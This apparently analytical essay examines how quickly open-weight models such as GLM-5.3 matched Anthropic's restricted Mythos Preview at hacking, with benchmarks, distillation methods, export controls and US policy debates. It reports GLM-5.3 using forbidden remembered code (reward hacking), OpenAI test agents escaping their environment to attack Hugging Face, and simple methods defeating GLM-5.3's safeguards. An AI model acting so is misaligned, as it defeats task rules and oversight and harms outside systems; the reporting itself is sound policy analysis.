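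The end point is open to dispute too. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, 70 days after Glasswing began, had matched Mythos at finding bugs. But GLM-5.2 scored 24% to Mythos Preview's 57% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks on part of the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 was still far behind in the ability that had worried Anthropic most.

A stricter judge might reject GLM-5.3 as well, since it scores five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cyber index. The next candidate would be Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Ament and colleagues think might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. Its weights came out on 4 November, 211 days after the Glasswing announcement. So the head start was between 70 and 211 days, depending on how much of Mythos Preview's ability an open-weight model has to match.

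### How close is the match?

Z.ai had commercial reasons to present GLM-5.3 as equal to Mythos Preview. The company listed its shares in Hong Kong in January and has announced plans to raise more capital in Shanghai, according to CAISI. Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen describe the launch as a challenge to the restricted access that Mythos represents.

The table's scores come from Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, except for Mythos Preview's. Its CyberGym score comes from *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, and its ExploitBench score comes from CAISI. ExploitGym is another test of building exploits. GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs itself, rates professional work.

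| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.1% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 57% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved of 869 (six-hour limit) | 39 | 130 | – | 247 | 293 |
| GDPval-AA, rating | 1508 | 1769 | – | 1743 | 1730 |

News coverage of the launch concentrated on CyberGym, the least informative row. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model narrowly beat Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model. It gives Mythos 5 a score of 83.8%, the same figure Z.ai lists for Fable 5. Z.ai ran the test once on 1,507 tasks, which gives a margin of error of almost two points either way, so the top four scores are effectively tied. *GLM-5.3* (2026), from the Italian technology site noze, also objects that CyberGym measures something other than finding a vulnerability.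 In the paper that introduced the test, people checked 759 program crashes and confirmed only nine new flaws.

ExploitBench separates the models better. GLM-5.3 comes within three points of Mythos Preview there and is almost 24 points below Fable 5. An open-weight model had nearly caught up with the closed model of April, while the closed models of the summer had moved well ahead. (Different organisations ran the two tests being compared, so a gap of three points could easily be zero or six.)

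In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten runs in July. A developer can improve a restricted model without changing its name, so an open-weight model may match the version that prompted the restriction and still trail the version that defenders are using.

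#### The outside assessments

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. It found the model to be the most capable at hacking of any with open weights, as Fasano and colleagues report in Anthropic's own analysis of 29 September. Anthropic's conclusion was that GLM-5.3 builds exploits almost as well as Mythos Preview, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026). (Le Fil IA is a French news site that publishes automated summaries, in this case of an article in The Decoder.)

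CAISI is part of a government that competes with China over AI, and Anthropic sells rival models and defends restricting access to them. Both therefore had some reason to make an unrestricted Chinese model look dangerous. Anthropic also had a reason to play down the model's abilities, since it gains little from telling customers that a free model is nearly as good as one it would not sell them.

Japan's AI Safety Institute, which had less at stake, found in its evaluation of 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That agrees with Z.ai's figures for ExploitBench, which rose by a factor of 2.2, so Z.ai probably didn't exaggerate the improvement. The finding doesn't show how close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview.

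Irregular, a company that tests such models, found that GLM-5.3 used remembered code even when the testers forbade it. Pogorelec says the researchers interpreted this as reward hacking, or getting the expected answer by breaking the rules of the task. Memory may also have helped on CyberGym, which uses known flaws, though correcting for it might lower the closed models' scores too. GLM-5.3's three successes in Irregular's simulated attacks are more convincing evidence of its ability, because the scenarios drew on real incidents and the model had to recover from failed approaches.

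#### Epoch's Firefox experiment

GLM-5.3 can't have produced Epoch AI's results from memory, because Ament and colleagues tested it on the six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, after its weights were public. When an open-source browser's developers fix a flaw, the corrected code is usually visible before users receive the update. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only what was public on the day of each release. It produced a working attack on all six versions, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each, and the fastest took 12 hours.

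This is the best evidence that the ability exists outside benchmarks. Epoch AI doesn't sell either model, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, confirmed part of the result by fixing a flaw that Epoch reported.

Although each attack was cheap, Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, or about $17,000 for each of six versions. The total includes preliminary tests and a realistic offline copy of the target. They wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with few resources, but most such hackers could not have paid for this work. Another team that obtained the finished set-up could avoid most of the cost.

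The six successes were not fully independent either. The attacks on the most recent versions all needed a second, undisclosed flaw as well as the one the published fix revealed. Mozilla repaired that second flaw on 27 October, so the next version should have been harder to attack. Epoch also spent around $100,000 trying to attack Chrome, without success. Le Fil IA, by contrast, reports that the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 in Anthropic's tests. Both results could be right if Anthropic used known flaws in one part of the browser, as ExploitBench does, while Epoch attacked the complete current version.

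On this evidence, GLM-5.3 is close enough to Mythos Preview that the restraint has effectively ended. The remaining gap is small compared with the improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3.

### What 143 days bought

Fasano and colleagues report that defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Finding a vulnerability protects people only once it is fixed, and this figure does not show how many were fixed.

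A rough calculation shows how much the difference could matter. Assume that a repair takes three months on average and that every open flaw has the same chance of repair each day. If defenders had found all the flaws on the first day, about 79% would have had a repair after 143 days. They must have found many of them later, though. If they found them at a steady rate over a period *T*, and *m* is the average repair time, the share with a repair by the end is

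1 − (1 − e^(−*T*/*m*)) ÷ (*T*/*m*)

With *T* at 143 days and *m* at 91, the share of flaws repaired is about half, so about 5,000 of the 10,000 would still have been unrepaired when GLM-5.3's weights came out. If repairs took six months on average, the share repaired would fall to 31%. The real number depends on repair times, which vary enormously between a browser now updated every week and a hospital's old equipment.

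Some of those discoveries would have happened without the restraint. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models. Aisle, a security company with its own AI agents, said it was beating Mythos on several tests. GPT-5.5 was also on sale for the last 127 of the 143 days. The benefit of restricted access is therefore fewer than 10,000 discovered flaws, even before subtracting any that remain unrepaired. But defenders working with Mythos Preview knew they had a deadline, which may have made them work faster.

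Fixes also create a risk before users install them. An attacker can use any fix that a Glasswing member publishes to find the flaw it corrects, and Epoch's experiment shows that an open-weight model can now do this within two days. In April, few attackers had the time and expertise to do it. A large batch of fixes therefore protects people who update promptly but may leave others worse off than if nobody had found the flaws. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and shortening the wait between a test version and its release. They don't say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

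The people who are slowest to install updates are often the least able to do so. SecureWorld's article includes a warning that cheap open-weight attack tools will do the most damage to devices such as security cameras, door controls and heating systems, whose owners seldom install updates and may not know what is on their networks. Neither 143 nor 211 days would have been enough to replace much of that equipment.

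Software with private code may still have had some protection in October. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work backwards from a Windows fix to the flaw it repairs, even though Microsoft does not publish Windows' code. Ament and colleagues had not tried this with an open-weight model, though they expect the threat to grow. If open-weight models can't yet do it, Anthropic's restraint still holds for that ability.

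In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, security researcher Joshua Saxe doubts that the restraint addressed the right danger. He argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy. A gang that can privately run a fairly good agent gets help with many steps of its work, from breaking in to spreading through a network, without a company monitoring it. By that argument, the important date was 16 June, and Anthropic's restraint delayed a rarer danger. Saxe's argument is persuasive for fraud and extortion, where old flaws and stolen passwords often suffice. It is weaker for attacks on well-defended software, since GLM-5.2 had less than half of GLM-5.3's score at building exploits.

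### What open developers held back

Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments, while the company tested and strengthened its safeguards. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said that to the best of their knowledge no Chinese developer had publicly justified delaying weights on safety grounds before.

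Z.ai's partners included Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies such as Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. They found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, more than 1,000 of them of medium or high risk, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3*. Some were in the core of Android, Windows and macOS. Z.ai and its partners had already found these flaws when Z.ai announced the model, so some repairs may have begun before then. If repairs began only at the announcement, with the same three-month average repair time as before, about 14% of the flaws would have been repaired by the time anyone could download the model that found them.

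Two weeks is about a tenth of Glasswing's 143 days. It is long enough to test safeguards and warn the makers of the most important software, but not long enough for most repairs to reach users. Z.ai also tried to help defenders by launching OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to search code for flaws, as described in *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

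Z.ai also had an argument against holding back for longer. It said that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not controlled by a few closed-model companies. Glasswing did include the Linux Foundation and 40 other software organisations, but a volunteer maintaining one widely used program was unlikely to be among them, so Anthropic's restraint delayed help for that volunteer. The release of GLM-5.3's weights gave such volunteers access to the tool, but attackers got it on the same day.

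#### Safeguards after the download

GLM-5.3 came with request screening, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. These safeguards did little in Epoch's experiment, even on servers where Z.ai or another host could apply all three. Ament and colleagues described the task as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would, and no provider blocked them, including Z.ai. Fasano and colleagues found that simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

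Other people have since modified the model in ways that Z.ai cannot reverse. Versions without restrictions were circulating by the end of September, according to Le Fil IA. The model was downloaded 410,074 times in a month from Z.ai's Hugging Face page, which lists 37 compressed versions. It has 753 billion parameters and, even at 8 bits per parameter, fits on a single rented server with eight H200 chips, so a competent team could have deployed it with almost no delay.

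*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two companies require organisations to register before using the models most capable of building exploits. "Permanent" is an overstatement, since a closed developer can relax its rules at any time. By 23 June OpenAI had made its specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive as well as more capable, Axios reported. But a closed developer can also tighten its rules again, an option Z.ai gave up for GLM-5.3 at the end of August.

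#### Moonshot removes the material

Moonshot chose a measure that is harder to undo, removing material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but erased only about a sixth of its improvement over its predecessor, which had scored 33%.

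Someone who wants the missing knowledge has to train the model again or supply the information while it works, because downloading the model or rewording a request doesn't bring it back. That requirement probably stops people who would only type requests into a ready-made agent.

The removal would do much less against an organised group, as GLM-5.3's history suggests. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the gains came from post-training, in which a developer teaches an already trained model particular kinds of work. This more than doubled the ExploitBench score in the 59 days between GLM-5.2's release and GLM-5.3's announcement. A group with similar skills could surely recover nine and a half points on K3.1 Pro, if it had the hardware to train a model of that size. The removal may also fail to slow a model that is already good at programming, since much of the skill needed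 to repair software is useful for attacking it.

Moonshot's measure lasts longer in the model itself, but it also leaves defenders with a weaker tool. Z.ai's delay ended on the day of the release, and its lasting effect is limited to any software people repaired beforehand.

### From hacking to other work by agents

The restraint on Mythos Preview held for about five months after its announcement. This is a single measurement in one field, and its start and end are disputed. It also can't show what would have happened without the restraint. Z.ai might still have reached the same point in August, or it might have got there earlier if Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on sale in April and let rivals learn from the model's answers.

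GPT-5.5 offers a partial comparison because its ability is similar to that of Mythos, but OpenAI sold it to the public while Anthropic did not sell Mythos that way. Epoch AI notes that no catastrophe followed, which some people take as a sign that the fears about Mythos were exaggerated. However, OpenAI applied safeguards for ordinary customers and could close their accounts. The uneventful launch may mean that the ability was less dangerous than Anthropic feared, or that OpenAI's control through the API worked. These explanations lead to opposite predictions about GLM-5.3, which has no such control once someone downloads it.

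Hacking may spread faster than other abilities because a program can check whether an attack worked, which makes the skill well suited to reinforcement learning. Z.ai writes that GLM-5.3's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", although Axios reports that the company had specifically trained the model on such tasks in controlled environments. Developers who want better coding agents also have to train much of the same skill, so hacking ability can improve even when nobody is aiming for it.

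At the most difficult level, however, Z.ai's own scores show GLM-5.3 further behind in hacking than in general agent work. It is slightly ahead of Fable 5 on GDPval-AA, which rates professional work. On FrontierSWE, a test of hard software projects run by the outside company Proximal, it came second to Fable 5, 78% to 88%, KrASIA reported. On ExploitBench, it trailed by almost 24 points. Hacking is also the field in which open developers have begun to hold back some capabilities, and few would remove accounting from a model's training to keep people from automating it.

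Irregular's instruction tests may matter more than the exploit scores for a limit on how long agents may work unsupervised. The company advises organisations to check how reliably a model like GLM-5.3 follows restrictions before giving it more access or autonomy. If an open-weight agent fails that check, an organisation has a reason to keep using a closed one despite its limits, even after the two are equally good at hacking.

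## Company and government decisions that lengthen or shorten the lag

The lag in hacking would have been longer if Z.ai had held back GLM-5.3's weights for two months instead of two weeks, or had never released them. Companies also affect the lag when they choose whether to publish their best models and how much rivals can learn by querying a closed one. Governments affect it when they decide who may buy chips for training and what developers may release.

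### Who publishes weights

Companies change their minds about publishing model weights. Meta, whose Llama models once led the field, at first kept its Muse Spark model closed. consensusdrift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes a judgement, apparently about Muse Spark, that the model was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form. In October Meta published Muse Spark Open, with extra safety training. Alibaba, after years of publishing Qwen models, launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing the weights, Bloomberg reported.

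Some American companies have begun to publish large open-weight models. Thinking Machines has released Inkling, Reflection AI released Beam in early October, and Amazon released Ergo in December. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains whenever more people run models on their own hardware, whoever made the models. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models and would lose much of that income by giving them away.

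Chinese developers publish their models' weights partly because they are short of chips. According to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), China's support for open weights is a deliberate response to that shortage and also gives Chinese chipmakers a model to optimise for. Publishing also helped Moonshot when it ran out of capacity for Kimi K3, because other companies could serve the model on chips that Moonshot didn't have to buy.

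### If the Chinese developers stopped

If one company stopped releasing its models' weights, the lag would grow only slightly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 tied with Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 60 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. GLM-5.3's weights came out 32 days after K3's, so if Moonshot had kept K3 closed, people would have waited about a month longer for a downloadable model with that score.

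The loss of all the leading Chinese developers would matter much more. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier at release, and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind. If a developer's limits on its agents last until an open-weight model catches up, they would therefore last nearly six months instead of about two. Few developers elsewhere could replace the Chinese ones. consensusdrift considers France's Mistral the closest thing to a leading open-weight developer outside the United States and China, and describes its year as quiet.

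The change would not show up at once, because nobody can withdraw the Chinese weights that people have already downloaded. Closed models reached K3.1 Pro's score around 1 September. If American open-weight models continued to trail by 175 days, one would match K3.1 Pro around 23 February 2027. Until then, K3.1 Pro would remain the best model to download, and the lag would grow by a day every day.

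This estimate assumes that American developers would keep the same pace without Chinese releases to learn from. Lambert points out that Chinese companies build on one another's published work and that much academic research now uses Qwen, as it once used Llama. American open-weight developers draw on the same research, so they might slow down too. But they would also face less competition, and companies that had relied on Chinese models would be looking for a replacement, which might persuade more American companies to publish their models.

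### Distillation through a closed interface

Even when a developer keeps its model's weights secret, rivals can train their own models on the answers it sells, because each answer is an example of how the model behaves. This is called distillation.

The rival opens accounts or buys access from a reseller. It then sends the stronger model many tasks of the kind it wants its own model to perform, and records the answers along with any visible reasoning and tool calls. It discards answers that fail a check, such as programs that don't run, and trains its own model to predict the rest piece by piece, much as the model first learned from ordinary text. In another version, the stronger model only grades the weaker model's attempts, and the grades guide reinforcement learning. scaling01 notes that distillation in the strict sense requires access to the stronger model itself, but that people now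 use the word for grading too.

This saves the rival from having to find good solutions to hard tasks by trial and error. It also saves computing power, which matters most to a developer that can't buy enough chips.

#### The accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026). The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, few enough for many of them to pass as busy customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes resellers that spread traffic over networks of such accounts and replace each one Anthropic bans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

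DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, at just over 150,000 exchanges, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. That is about 1% of the total, and some of the exchanges used Claude as a grader. So few exchanges seem unlikely to account for most of DeepSeek's progress, though Anthropic can count only those from accounts it finds. Anthropic says it traced some of the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. It relied mainly on its own logs, with support from other companies in some cases.

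The US government has made the same accusation. In April the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). In July he accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3.

The dates limit how much Fable can have contributed to K3. By scaling01's count, Anthropic launched Fable 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. In those five weeks, Moonshot would have had to collect Fable's answers, train on them and test the result. That is plausible for the last stage of training but not for all the training of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot could have used answers from earlier Claude models over a longer period.

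In July, Microsoft, Meta and others signed an open letter that defends distillation as a widely used way to improve and test models. Willison found this the only surprising passage in the letter and noted that Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios as saying that legitimate distillation plays "a vital role" in open innovation. The government and Anthropic object specifically to competitors using false accounts to copy a model on a large scale, against the terms of use.

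#### How many months does it save?

Nobody has a good estimate of how much distillation shortens the lag. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says it can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's, but that doesn't tell us how far behind they would be without it. Lambert thinks constant distillation probably explains a large part of how open-weight models keep up, though he thinks it matters less now that models learn more from practice than from another model's answers.

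scaling01 looked for signs of distillation in benchmark scores and found that Chinese developers' scores had risen faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025. Distillation could produce this pattern. So could the ordinary advantage of a follower, who can see which methods worked, or extra training on the skills that popular benchmarks test. scaling01 also compared only the two Chinese companies that were improving fastest, which would exaggerate the trend.

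Anthropic's recent defences may provide a better test of how much distillation shortens the lag. Zhou reports that in October the company began to detect large-scale copying, lower suspected accounts' quotas and charge them for some requests that return nothing useful. Anthropic says these measures cut the amount of reasoning that a copier can extract by 90 to 99%. If distillation saves several months, open-weight models trained from now on should fall noticeably further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out too soon afterwards to show this effect. If the lag is longer next year but the supply of chips has also changed by then, it will be hard to tell which caused the increase.

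One of these defences also restricts ordinary agent builders. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that customers using the newest models can no longer edit the earlier conversation around the model's recorded reasoning. Scaffolds sometimes do this for good reasons, such as shortening a record that has grown too long. Anthropic offers other ways to make such changes, but builders have to adapt their software. Builders who find this annoying have another reason to try an open-weight model, which has no such rule.

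#### Abilities that may not transfer

Kimi K3 was strong on general tests but scored only 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 76% for the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* attributes this gap to developers' limits on what their models will answer. Anthropic's classifiers block requests for advanced attacks, so anyone who copies Claude's answers to train another model would collect few examples of such attacks. If this is right, a classifier on the API keeps an ability from customers and also slows rivals who would otherwise release models with that ability.

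The evidence is thin, because K3 might have scored the same if Moonshot had never used Claude and had not trained K3 to attack software. GLM-5.3 also shows that blocked answers don't hold a determined developer back for long, because Z.ai improved it through practice in simulated environments, which needs no teacher model. Classifiers may protect an ability for longer when only an expert can judge the result, as in planning a complicated laboratory experiment.

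### Chips and export controls

A chip shortage could explain much of the lag, even apart from any effect of distillation. Since most leading open-weight models are Chinese, American limits on chip sales to China affect when new ones are released. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits these limits with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead. According to Cheung and Wang, leading Chinese founders say their country is about two years behind in computing power.

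A developer two years behind in computing power can trail by less than two years in model capability, because better algorithms also improve models and spread more easily than chips. Suppose the leaders' computing power triples every year, and improved algorithms, which everyone soon learns, make each chip three times as useful every year. The leaders' effective computing power then grows ninefold a year. A rival two years behind in chips has a ninth of the leaders' computing power but the same algorithms, so it trails by one year. If these assumed growth rates are roughly right, a lag of three to six months means that Chinese developers have made up another six to nine months in other ways. Possible reasons include distillation and the time that closed developers spend on safety testing before they release a model.

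Access to chips doesn't guarantee a short lag. Amazon can buy all the American chips it can afford, yet Ergo trailed the closed frontier by almost six months. In July, scaling01 also found Google behind the leading Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index. Skill, priorities and whether a company decides to publish also matter.

How well the controls work is also uncertain. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the controls cover. If so, K3 is poor evidence of what a developer can achieve without such chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese companies' remote access, according to a summary from CNAS, a Washington think tank. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points, but that a developer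 loses control of weights once it publishes them. Chip controls act before publication, but they may also encourage it, since a company that can't buy enough chips to serve its customers has a stronger reason to publish its weights.

### When a rival's release loosens a restraint

The leading closed developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have considered what they would do if a less careful rival caught up. Each publishes a safety framework that sets out which safeguards a model needs as it becomes more dangerous.

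OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it adjust its required safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar provision. Anthropic promised that if it lowered its safeguards for this reason, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government for regulation. Google DeepMind was less specific in its February 2025 framework, which said that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. All three companies revise these documents often.

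A clause like OpenAI's can permit a company to relax a restraint after an open release. Suppose a company requires a person to approve every step its agent takes in a hacking task, because it fears that 100 criminal groups would otherwise use the agent. Then a comparable open-weight model comes out, and 90 of those groups can run it. Dropping the approval rule would now help only the ten groups that can't. The rule still slows down every legitimate security team as much as it did before, but the company can reasonably argue that its benefit has shrunk by nine tenths.

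One weakness of this argument is that the company itself judges whether the rival's model is comparable, and it earns more if the answer is yes. Another is that an open-weight model sets a very low standard. Nobody can monitor a downloaded copy or ban its user, so almost any safeguard on a closed model is "more protective". OpenAI's last condition would therefore do little to stop a large reduction in safeguards after an open release, although it could matter a great deal if the rival were another closed developer.

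The calculation also counts only the people who lack an ability because of the restraint. Some of the 90 groups would stay on the closed model out of habit or because it works better, and the developer could still monitor them and close their accounts. A developer that dropped required approval but kept monitoring would retain much of the benefit of overseeing these groups. If it dropped both, it would give up oversight that it still had after the open release.

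### Washington debates a ban

American officials had considered restricting Chinese open-weight models before Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which would have cut off American users who had no licence. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped these plans, but some of those officials had left by the time K3 appeared.

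The idea soon returned when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Officials also discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers, according to a New York Times report described in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

Much of the industry objected. In the open letter published on 24 July, Microsoft (2026), Meta and the other signatories argue that open weights make advanced AI more widely available and give American companies more control over the technology they depend on. Nvidia's Jensen Huang promoted the letter in his first post on X. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their competition. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes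 the underlying fear as one of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic both denied wanting a ban. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that the company believed in access and that more models were a good thing, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. But The New York Times reported that the two companies had pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals. Both accounts could be true, because a company can oppose a ban and still support measures that would delay its rivals. Amodei proposes tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The first two would probably lengthen the lag.

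Amodei rightly argues that a ban on use by American businesses would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to operate as legitimate American businesses. The ban would mostly lengthen the lag for people who obey the law, so closed developers' limits would last longer for the customers who cause the least concern. An American company that could no longer use Kimi K3.1 Pro would have to fall back on Ergo, which was about three months further behind on 3 December, while a gang could keep using the Kimi weights.

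Supporters of restrictions have a better case for measures that affect what developers publish. On 17 August, after the launch of GLM-5.3, Brockman warned that open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Amodei disputes the open letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He gives the example of biology, where making a dangerous virus might take much less time than developing and distributing a vaccine.

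Both sides can cite an incident from July. The Decoder reported that agents OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which used open-weight models to defend itself. The attack showed how dangerous capable hacking agents can be, but the agents belonged to a closed developer, and the defenders benefited from models they could run freely.

#### The August decision

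On 4 August the administration told AI companies that it would not safety-test open-weight models, according to Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026). Under its new framework, developers of closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities could voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). The decision did not settle what to do about Chinese models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says the administration seems more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition.

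Testing only closed models affects the lag in an unexpected way, as the table shows. The table uses the earlier example, in which a company keeps a model to itself for two months (rounded to 60 days) and an open-weight model matches it 4.4 months (rounded to 134 days) after its public release. It assumes that a test delays a release by the full 30 days, and it leaves out the time people need to set up the open-weight model.

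| Developers that wait 30 days | Internal period | Lag | Holding time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 134 days | 194 days |
| Closed only | 90 days | 104 days | 194 days |
| Open-weight only | 60 days | 164 days | 224 days |
| Both | 90 days | 134 days | 224 days |

If a testing rule delays only closed models by a month, the published lag shrinks by a month, but people can download a comparable open-weight model on the same day as before. (The open-weight release may also slip if its developer needs the closed model's answers for training.) If the rule delays both kinds of model by a month, the lag stays the same, but everyone waits a month longer for the unrestricted ability. Anyone judging the rule by the published lag would therefore draw the wrong conclusion in both cases.

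The administration soon reconsidered, and by 13 August it was preparing to include open-weight models in its testing framework once they reached frontier-level abilities, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). Two months later the framework was still unpublished, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models it covers among the things the public didn't know. Even if it includes open-weight models, a voluntary American test would do little to delay the leading ones while most of them come from China. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons.

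#### Rules for government buyers

No general ban has followed. Zhou reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Members of Congress have focused instead on what the government buys. A House bill introduced on 1 October would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba. Neither had become law when Zhou wrote.

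The defence bill also covers derivative models, including those made by further training or distilling a restricted model. Composer 2, which Cursor built from Kimi K2.5, would presumably count. A software company that hopes to sell to the Pentagon might avoid Chinese weights in all its products, because maintaining two versions is expensive. It would then have to choose between closed models, with their developers' limits, and the slower American open-weight models.

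On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### European and Chinese rules

The European Union's AI Act does not ban publishing model weights. It exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless a model poses what the act calls systemic risk. The act presumes such a risk when training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, developers of models above that threshold have had to assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents.

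The largest open-weight models are probably above it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each active parameter and each token. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters per token, so it reaches the line at

10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^13

or 16 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount of training text for a model of that size. The duties add work before a release, which could delay it slightly, but a developer that meets them can still publish.

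China's government could affect the lag far more, since it has authority over the companies that determine the lag. Cheung and Wang see Beijing moving towards a tiered system. Developers could release basic models freely, but would need a security review for frontier models and would have to keep the most sensitive ones in China. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reported closed-door talks on the subject since June. It advised companies that depend on a Chinese model to have a backup, because future versions might not come with downloadable weights.

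On 16 October the Chinese government published draft export controls covering 23 AI technologies. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The prohibitions would also cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The headline of DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) suggests that the controls could also cover the best general models.

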